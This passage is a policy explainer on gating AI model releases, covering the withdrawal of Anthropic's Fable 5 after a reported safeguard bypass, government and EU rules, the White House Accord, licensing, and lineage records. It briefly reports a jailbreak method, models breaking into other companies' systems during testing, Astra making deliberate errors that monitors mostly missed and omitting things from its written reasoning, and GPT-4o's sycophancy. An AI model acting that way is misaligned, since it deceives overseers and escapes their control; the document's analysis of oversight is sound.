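Experts who tested whether the model could help with biological weapons generally used an earlier version of the weights, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Such a version is useful for testing because refusals can hide a model's abilities. But Anthropic did not directly compare it with the final model, and only expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous abilities.

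The arrangement also depends on nobody stealing the weights, because anyone who copied the weights behind Fable 5 would have the weights of Mythos 5. Anthropic thought a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt, for example by theft, could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Fable 5 was on the market for three days. Anthropic had told the US government about it several times before the launch and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report in which its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

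On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

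The directive did not explain the security concern in detail. Axios' sources said Amazon had reported that it could reach parts of the underlying Mythos model that posed a national security threat. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

Anthropic objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would essentially stop every frontier company from releasing new models. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and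 fair legal process based on technical facts.

Later tests supported Anthropic's description of the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. These are the company's own tests, but Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it.

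Anthropic and the administration also seem to have been judging different things. Anthropic considered what an attacker could get from Fable 5 as released, with its safeguards, and concluded that this was nothing new. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. By that test, GPT-5.5's ability to find the same flaws matters little, because the concern is what someone could do with the stronger underlying model if a better jailbreak followed. This would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users did not need to bypass Fable 5's classifiers.

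That worry is reasonable, but it applied equally on June 9, when the government let the launch go ahead. Anthropic said at launch that some jailbreaks would probably be found. Amazon's report was new evidence about the safeguards, but it was a weak reason for the government to reverse its decision unless it made a serious jailbreak look more likely.

### The terms of Fable 5's return

The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to stop the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

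Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that only slightly evaded them would still produce nothing dangerous. It regarded the Amazon technique as a minor jailbreak of this kind. The new classifier added little protection if Anthropic was right, and it interrupted programmers more often. If the government was right to be alarmed, blocking one technique offered little reassurance about the next. Government testers had examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see what had to change before the model could return.

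Anthropic promised the government several things:

- early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers;
- prompt warning of significant jailbreaks, and a chance to test the fixes;
- dedicated staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

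The government lifted its order, but Anthropic's announcement lists no government promise about when it would issue another. Anthropic was still asking for a durable, transparent process. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

OpenAI faced a milder restriction. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Limiting a model before a wide launch is much less disruptive than removing it afterwards, because few people depend on it yet.

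### Astra's restricted cyber abilities

OpenAI combined all three kinds of limited release when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model would go first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity defenders, and to paying customers "in the coming days". Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the model would by default help with defensive work, such as reviewing code for security flaws, but not with creating exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through Daybreak.

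Daybreak has two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards, while Daybreak Red offered a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Blue was similar to Mythos 5 in that approved users got the ordinary model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic gave its two configurations different names, but OpenAI used the name Astra for both the restricted model and the one available through Blue. The shared name can confuse readers of test results. For example, OpenAI notes that some of its published cyber scores for Astra reflect Blue access rather than the default product.

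OpenAI can also vary the restrictions by account. It trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high-risk, so two people can get different answers from the same weights.

The monitoring applies whenever Astra uses tools for an outside customer. In ChatGPT or Codex, if it detects that the model may be doing something unauthorised, it can pause the task and ask the user to review the action. For developers who connect their own software, the task simply stops. Asking the user makes sense when the model may have exceeded its instructions, since the user knows what those were. It would offer little protection against a user who wanted the harmful result, so OpenAI relies on its other safeguards for misuse.

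These restrictions also affect legitimate users. OpenAI expected them to interrupt some harmless work, including work unrelated to security. It acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that some organisations would be unable to use Astra to fix their own weaknesses. Daybreak reduces these effects, and OpenAI says the programme includes 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. However, as OpenAI admits more of them, it can know less about each, and the programme comes closer to a public release with fewer safeguards.

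### What a workable withdrawal needs

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours partly because customers could still use its other models, including Opus 4.8, which already received blocked requests from Fable 5. A developer needs to know which earlier version it can return to, what tests that version passed, and whether its safeguards are still up to date. In the example of checkpoints A and B, the company could replace B with A. The old programming fault would return, but customers would be using the version that the safety team had tested. The company would need to have kept A, and its engineers would use the lineage record to identify which file to load.

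Customers also have to be able to switch to another model. A person in a chat window can pick one from a menu, but a company that has built its software around one model may find that another gives different answers or fails at some tasks. Companies are better prepared if they set up and test a fallback before they need it. The model's developer also has to know everywhere the model is running. Anthropic also offered Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services, and had to restore access on each.

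The Fable 5 order was unusually blunt because it depended on nationality, which Anthropic could not check. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the case by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need nationality checks. Such checks would let a developer cut off fewer people, but every user would lose some privacy. Restricting a particular ability would be less intrusive. If the concern was that Fable 5 helped people find software flaws, Anthropic could in principle have sent every security request to Opus 4.8 while it worked on a fix, without affecting other users.

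Both sides also need to know what conditions would allow the model to return. Anthropic has proposed part of a standard for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what people can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on added capability, because weaker models could do the same. It might score higher on how easily someone could turn it into an attack, since it involved little more than asking the model to fix some code.

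The proposal, as published in June, does not explain how to combine the four scores. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms the severity, but it does not say at what score a model should go offline or what evidence should allow it to return.

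## What laws, governments and agreements between companies require

The export-control order against Fable 5 was improvised, because no American law sets out a procedure for refusing an AI model's release. Under most existing rules, a company must publish or file a document, or is asked to let someone test the model. Very few rules allow anyone outside the company to forbid a launch.

| | Document | Test | Power to forbid |
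|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A framework, and a report on each model | The company must test for severe risks | The European Commission can order a recall, but nobody approves a model beforehand |
| California's SB 53 | A framework, and a report at release | The company discloses whether and how it tests | None, only fines afterwards |
| US executive order of June 2026 | None for the public | Voluntary early access for the government | None |
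| White House Accord | Reports to a board committee | Outside checks on the company's controls | None |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the models could do serious harm across the European market. A Commission notice in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic) in training. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must then assess and reduce its risks.

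The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, and companies that follow the Code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed, but it must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

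Under the Safety and Security chapter, a company first writes a framework that explains how it will assess severe risks and how much risk it will accept. It then assesses each model for the same four kinds of risk as OpenAI's framework. The company may go ahead only if it decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. It sends a Model Report containing the reasons for this decision, the test results and the safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

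This makes a release gate compulsory for signatories, but each company still runs its own. The Code requires a company to set its own standard for acceptable risk and keep to it. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and the full one up to 15 business days later. Customers could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office has all the evidence.

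The AI Office's main powers apply after a model is released. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, commission independent evaluations that include access to source code, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) also lists model recalls as a possible enforcement action. A recall would do little about weights that people have already downloaded, so the office would have to act before a company publishes them.

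The office seems to prefer persuasion for now. It spent the year before August in technical discussions with developers about how they assess risk, and a Commission official told Tech Policy Press that it intends to continue a "constructive dialogue". Dialogue may well produce better reports than an early fine would. But it is still unclear whether the office would order a popular model off the market if the developer objected.

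### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Some duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

Those larger companies must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and review it every year. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* lists what the reports cover, including the model's capabilities, intended uses, usage restrictions and the results of catastrophic risk assessments. Companies that already put this information in a system card meet the reporting requirement, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier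 Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

The law sets no minimum for the tests themselves. According to an official California State Assembly bill analysis, it prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Read literally, that wording would let a developer comply by stating that it had not assessed some of these risks. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required much more, including safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

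SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company follows its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than an hour. The EU could fine the same company up to $300 million.

SB 53 also penalizes companies for breaking their commitments, but it lets them withdraw those commitments. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. A company that changes its framework has to publish the new text and justify the change, so outsiders at least find out. But a careful lawyer would probably advise the company to promise less in the first place.

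Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. Large developers also send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These assessments give the state some information about unreleased models. But because they follow a schedule, a company could start using a dangerous model internally in January and first report on it in March.

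Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, takes a more favourable view of SB 53, calling it "a critical first step". It argues that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules, so they should let companies design their own precautions, make them disclose the evidence, and give officials the means to check it. On this view, the law works if it produces evidence for better laws later.

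But the team also wants California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The first request resembles a complaint that Americans for Responsible Innovation made a year earlier. California has made faster progress on getting companies to disclose information than on checking whether it is true. This is understandable, since companies can publish a document in weeks, while a state needs years to train people who can verify it.

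The Carnegie team says SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Under either state's law, the company still decides whether to release a model and then has to account for that decision.

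### Testing by the US government

The federal government's main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and gave the institute no right to stop a launch.

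President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, that encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump was due to sign that draft in late May but delayed after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the order as focused on cybersecurity. That focus explains why the order includes infrastructure operators, who get a month to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool.

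A month is a fair amount of time for testing if the testers have the right model. In the example of checkpoints A and B, the company launched on March 20, so the government's access would have begun on February 18. The company did not save checkpoint A until March 1, and it saved B later. The government would have spent its first eleven days testing an ancestor of both, and unless the company kept sending new checkpoints, it would never have seen the checkpoint customers got.

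Outsiders cannot find out how the government handles this problem, because the testing framework behind the order was still secret months later. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that critics worry Washington "may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race". In a September 9 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition urged Trump to release the framework. Keeping some test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules on who gets access, for how long, and what happens when a test goes badly.

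The order doesn't give the government a veto, but a company would be unwise to treat the government's wishes as only advice. In June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to vetted partners before a wider launch, at the government's request. Such requests carry more weight because the government took Fable 5 offline the same month. But export controls are a poor substitute for a release rule, because their purpose is to keep technology from foreigners.

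Congress could replace this with a proper procedure. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a week in June when OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan put out a bipartisan draft bill. The White House also has a proposal, which AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises as overriding state AI laws and creating no new regulatory body. If Congress enacted that proposal, the state rules in California, New York and Illinois could lapse, with no new federal agency to take over the work.

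### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a two-way promise better known as the White House Accord. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". The text had no deadlines, but the White House announced some after a meeting on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets them out in full.

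| Layer | What the company promises | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment | Publish a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and fix any problems | Form it by December 31 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31 |
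| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports | Aim to meet by January 31 |

By early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that a model had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. In response, the Accord's first layer calls for controls that stop models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways", as well as controls for biological, chemical and cyber threats. These controls apply during training, so the Accord also covers models that a company never plans to release.

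The promises are loose, however. The six companies set their own minimum standards, which may differ. The White House asks only that companies "aim" to have their board committees meet in January, according to a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors start work a month before the standards exist and have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline so far and still have no audit result by the end of 2027.

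An auditor under the Accord checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether the model is safe. A monitor might work exactly as designed and still miss what Astra leaves out of its written reasoning, and the auditor could then correctly report that the controls were operating as intended. Nothing in the four layers lets the auditor or the government hold back a release if the report is bad.

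The Accord is voluntary, and its signatories call it "morally binding". A breach would embarrass a company and annoy an administration that has already taken one model offline. That gives companies a real incentive to comply, but it depends on who is in office. The Accord's more lasting use may be to get auditors inside companies that had none, because giving an existing auditor more powers is easier than creating a new one.

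### Permission for each release

A stricter system would require a company to get a regulator's permission before releasing a frontier model. The company would submit its evidence, and the regulator would examine it and perhaps run its own tests. Regulators already approve drugs and passenger aircraft this way. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke their licences.

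Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Much of that review concerns political content, so it provides little evidence of how well a regulator could judge the risk of cyberattack or loss of control. But China's experience shows that a large AI industry can grow under a registration requirement.

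One argument for licensing is that executives with a launch date now decide whether their own company's safeguards are good enough, by a standard they also chose. A regulator would have no product to sell and could hold all companies to one baseline, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now each use their own. A company that waited to release a model would not lose ground to a rival, because the rival would have to wait too. Licensing would also help companies in one way, by giving them a formal process. In the dispute over Fable 5, a licensing law could have given Anthropic written reasons, a standard to meet and a right of appeal.

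The most common objection to requiring a regulator's permission is delay. A month's wait postpones the model's benefits, including finding security flaws before attackers do. It can also keep a less safe model in use while the regulator reviews a safer one. How much this matters depends on how often a company needs permission. Companies that already spend weeks on testing can tolerate a month's wait for each major model, but the same wait for every change to the weights would stop them from fixing faults quickly and would probably tempt them to describe large changes as small ones.

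The number of versions that companies must submit also determines how much expertise the regulator needs. Suppose six companies each release four major models a year, and one review team needs 20 working days per model. That makes 480 team-days, or about two teams working all year, which any rich country could afford. If the companies had to submit ten versions of each model, the regulator would need about nineteen teams. Qualified reviewers are scarce, and the companies want to hire them too. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. A regulator short of experts might approve whatever it received, which would give the public false confidence.

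Companies might also respond to licensing by moving to a country without it. This would be less of a problem if the law applied where a company sells its model rather than where it trains it. The EU's AI Act already works this way, so an American company that wants European customers has to follow it. Moving would work better for models that a company uses only internally, because it would lose no customers, and for published weights, because anyone in the licensing country could download them from abroad. A country that requires licences could also get good models later than its neighbours.

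On balance, the argument for requiring permission looks good for the first release of a model well beyond anything already on the market, but poor for routine updates. A law that treated the two differently would need a reliable way to distinguish them. It would also face opposition in Washington, where the industry considered even a voluntary 90-day window excessive in May.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

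On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a gate that would apply to a whole generation of models at once. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passed each one. Altman and Brockman want the limits to be shared so that careful companies do not fall behind. OpenAI had been asking for common measurements and international standards since *Building standards for the next phase of AI* in September.

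Applying a shared limit requires a common measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A tester feeds the model a passage one token (a word or part of one) at a time and notes the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

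The companies would have to agree on the text and the units. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500, but one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5, which give perplexities of 7.4 and 12.2. The second model looks weaker only because it uses longer tokens. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score.

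Perplexity has an advantage over training computation, the measure used in today's laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR who thinks perplexity is much better than computation alone, because a large part of recent progress seems to come from using computation more efficiently. A company that doubled its efficiency could build a stronger model and stay under the same legal threshold, but the model's perplexity would still improve. OpenAI published its scores, although Pachocki, its chief scientist, acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

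Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

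The first and third problems both arise because companies measure loss on the pretrained model, before reinforcement learning begins. Checkpoints A and B came from the same pretrained model, so they would have the same score, however much three days of extra training had changed what B could do. A company at the limit could stop pretraining and put its effort into reinforcement learning. The score is easy to game because a company under a cap wants it to look worse, and could hold back some useful text from pretraining and teach the model the same material afterwards.

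By Kaplan's own account, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", not on perplexity alone. The limits would then depend heavily on those other measurements, which would probably include the capability tests that companies already find hard to interpret.

Deciding when a company may pass a limit would be at least as hard. OpenAI thinks the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Its monitors missed most of Astra's deliberate errors in testing, so someone could argue that Astra is already at that limit. OpenAI could reply that monitoring the model's actions still works well. Without a number fixed in advance, both positions are reasonable, and the company with the model would get to choose between them.

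Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Anthropic has partly answered the question of who would check. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access, and they would verify these figures. They could also check a loss score if Anthropic's rivals gave them access too.

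## What a lineage record contains

An auditor or outside evaluator needs to know which model a test result describes. The table for checkpoints A and B was enough for two versions and one change. A real model family has many more versions, and a single version can draw on several datasets and several other models, so the family's history is a graph.

### Nodes and operations

Each node in the graph is something a later step can use: a checkpoint, a dataset, a reward model (a model that scores answers during reinforcement learning), or a configuration, such as a system prompt with its classifier settings. Each edge is an operation that turned existing nodes into a new one. Most of these operations are kinds of training, but others are quantisation and merging, which combines the weights of two or more models without further training, for example by averaging them.

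Most operations have several inputs. Reinforcement learning needs a checkpoint, a set of tasks and a grader, so a record that links only the old checkpoint to the new one omits the tasks and the grader. SPDX, a standard format for listing the parts of a piece of software, can give the operation a separate entry. SPDX's *RelationshipType* defines "hasInput" and "hasOutput" links, which connect that entry to all of the operation's inputs and outputs.

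The graph can't contain a loop if every node is a specific version, because a checkpoint can only come from things that already existed. Loops appear when people use product names. For example, if a checkpoint from March graded answers for one saved in June, someone might write that "Claude helped train Claude", which sounds circular.

The record should also include candidates the developer abandoned. Suppose a team trains ten candidates and releases the only one that passes a safety test. If each unsafe candidate has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe candidates passes is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Leaving the nine failures out of the record would make the pass look like much stronger evidence of safety than it was.

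### What to write down about each operation

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a time-ordered log of technical steps and the decisions about them. For a training run, the log would include the versions of the code and data, the settings, the results and a hash of the resulting model. For a decision, it would include who made it and why, which version it applies to, and any conditions. A later reader also needs the dates and the amount of computing power used, which help show whether a change was a small adjustment or major training.

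Some details matter only for one kind of operation, and these are easy to forget.

| Operation | Inputs | Easy to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Datasets | The proportions of the mix, and what the filters removed |
| Fine-tuning | A checkpoint and examples | How many times the model saw each example |
| Reinforcement learning | A checkpoint, tasks and a grader | The version of the grader |
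| Distillation | A student model and a teacher's answers | The teacher's version and the system prompt it had |
| Merging | Two or more checkpoints | How much each one counted in the average |
| Quantisation | A checkpoint | The new precision, and any sample data used to set it |

A lineage record is meant to show a reader what the team did. Even a complete record will rarely let anyone repeat a frontier training run, because doing so costs too much and may give slightly different results on different hardware. Ojewale and colleagues also point out that their log gives the order of events but not their causes. If a model starts misbehaving the day after a change, the log gives a reason to suspect the change, but someone still has to investigate whether it was the cause.

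It is best to record all this as it happens. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten practitioners, including an engineer at a startup who said that the company usually puts off documentation and then suffers for it. Reconstructing a record later works poorly. In a trial at a large software company, automated searches filled in only 40% of the fields for models that other organisations had made. Ojewale and colleagues built a small prototype that attaches to common training software and adds an entry whenever a run starts or saves a checkpoint, so people only have to enter the approvals and the reasons for them.

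### How other models enter the graph

One model can shape another without sharing weights, by writing its training examples, grading its answers or filtering its data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 states that their training data included synthetic data from other models, and that Anthropic used classification to clean and filter the data. The card doesn't name the models involved.

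A model that writes training examples can pass on its mistakes and habits, and a grader passes on its preferences, as users' thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A filter's influence is the hardest to notice afterwards because it consists of what is missing. If a filter wrongly discards most of the text about medicines, the new model may give bad advice on doses, with no bad example in its training data to explain why.

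The record therefore needs to list the ancestors of datasets and reward models. Without these indirect links, a company could not trace every use of a misaligned model, which OpenAI's guidelines for training runs say it should be able to do.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company makes a family of models called Heron. It trains a base model, makes a chat version and a programming version from it, and uses the chat version to train a small, cheap model. In May, users find a way to make the chat version explain how to disable a home alarm system, and the company trains a patch.

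| Entry | Made from | Operation | Saved | Tests | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1 | Web text, version 3 | Pretraining | January 12 | Report 1: dangerous capabilities | Haas: further training only |
| Scorer 1, a reward model | Base 1; staff ratings, version 1 | Fine-tuning | January 30 | Agreement with human raters | Haas: use in training |
| Chat 1 | Base 1; conversations, version 2; Scorer 1 | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | February 20 | Report 2: dangerous capabilities and refusals | Haas: public release |
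| Code 1 | Base 1; programming tasks, version 1 | Reinforcement learning, graded by running the programs | February 27 | Report 3: dangerous capabilities and refusals | Haas: staff use only |
| Small-model answers, version 1 | Chat 1; a list of questions | Chat 1 answers the questions | March 20 | Spot checks | Haas: use in training |
| Mini 1 | An untrained small model; small-model answers, version 1 | Distillation | April 10 | Report 4: dangerous capabilities and refusals | Haas: public release |
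| Chat 1.1 | Chat 1; refusal examples, version 1 | Fine-tuning | May 4 | Report 5: refusals only | Dolan: public release |

Each row is a summary of a longer entry. The one for the patch might read:

| Field | Chat 1.1 |
|---|---|
| Reason | Users could get instructions for disabling alarms |
| Inputs | Chat 1; refusal examples, version 1 (6,000 examples) |
| Code and settings | Training code 4f2a; two passes through the examples |
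| Computing power | 64 chips for 5 hours |
| Run by | Iyer, post-training team |
| Hash begins | b81d |
| Tests | Report 5, on this checkpoint, May 4 |
| Decision | Dolan, duty release manager, approved public release on May 5 |
| Waiver | Tests for dangerous capabilities postponed until May 19 |
| In use as | "Heron Chat" from May 5, with system prompt 7 and classifier set 3 |

In June, someone discovers that version 2 of the conversations contained wrong drug doses. A search of the table for that dataset finds only Chat 1, but following the graph forward also finds Chat 1.1, which started from Chat 1's weights, and Mini 1, which was trained on Chat 1's answers. Base 1, Scorer 1 and Code 1 can be ruled out because no path leads to them from the faulty data. The company still has to test the other three models, since the patch may have changed nothing about doses and Mini 1 may not have been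 trained on any medical questions.

The public version of "Heron Chat" now runs Chat 1.1. The test report for that model is Report 5, which covers only refusals. Report 2 is more thorough, but it covers the parent model. The company therefore has no test for dangerous capabilities on the exact model it has released.

The record shows that Dolan approved the patch on May 5 under a waiver that postponed the missing tests for two weeks. If it still contains no further report in June, a reader can tell that the tests are overdue and that Dolan is the person to ask about them.

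### Why a product name is not a version

"Heron Chat" is a label that the company moved from Chat 1 to Chat 1.1. Companies that build on the model face the same problem with aliases in the API, the interface through which their software sends requests. The developer can point an alias such as "heron-chat-latest" at a new checkpoint overnight, and customers' code will keep running without any sign that the model has changed. The developer can also send a tenth of requests to a new version as a trial, so two people who use the same name on the same day may get different models.

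A dated name such as "heron-chat-0505" identifies a model better than an undated one, provided the developer never changes the weights behind it. It still may not identify the system prompt or the classifiers.

A model's name does not always identify its weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two names for the same weights, and results labelled "Fable 5" may include answers from Opus 4.8. A researcher therefore needs to record which requests Opus 4.8 answered.

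The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together national security agencies, recommends separate fields for a model's name, identifier, version, timestamp and hash. The EU's *Model Documentation Form*, which companies can use to meet the transparency rules in the Code of Practice, gives weaker guidance on identifying a model. It suggests a hash as evidence of a model's authenticity if the company distributes the files, or a web address if it offers the model as a service. A web address identifies a hosted model no better than an alias does, because it can stay the same when the company replaces the model.

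### The formats that exist

None of the common formats would hold the whole Heron record.

| Format | Parent models | Test results | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | In free text, if at all | Yes | Changes between releases, and who approved them |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Only models already on the market | No | Unreleased checkpoints, tests and approvals |
| SPDX 3.0.1 | Optional links | Optional | Links for distillation, merging, quantisation and approvals |
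| CycloneDX 1.7 | A list of ancestors | Yes | Approvals, in the official example |
| Machine-readable record of 2024 | A graph | Yes | Approvals, and the training details of closed models |

Model cards are written for people to read, usually by hand and at release. Rajbahadur and colleagues cite findings that over 60% of models on Hugging Face lack a complete card.

The EU form has a field for "model dependencies", but it covers only models previously placed on the market. Base 1 was never placed on the market, so the entry for Chat 1 would be "N/A". Chat 1 should appear in the form for Mini 1, in the space for methods and models used to make synthetic data. The form has room for about 400 words on the whole training process. It doesn't include test results, but this matters less because developers of the riskiest models have to put those in a separate Model Report.

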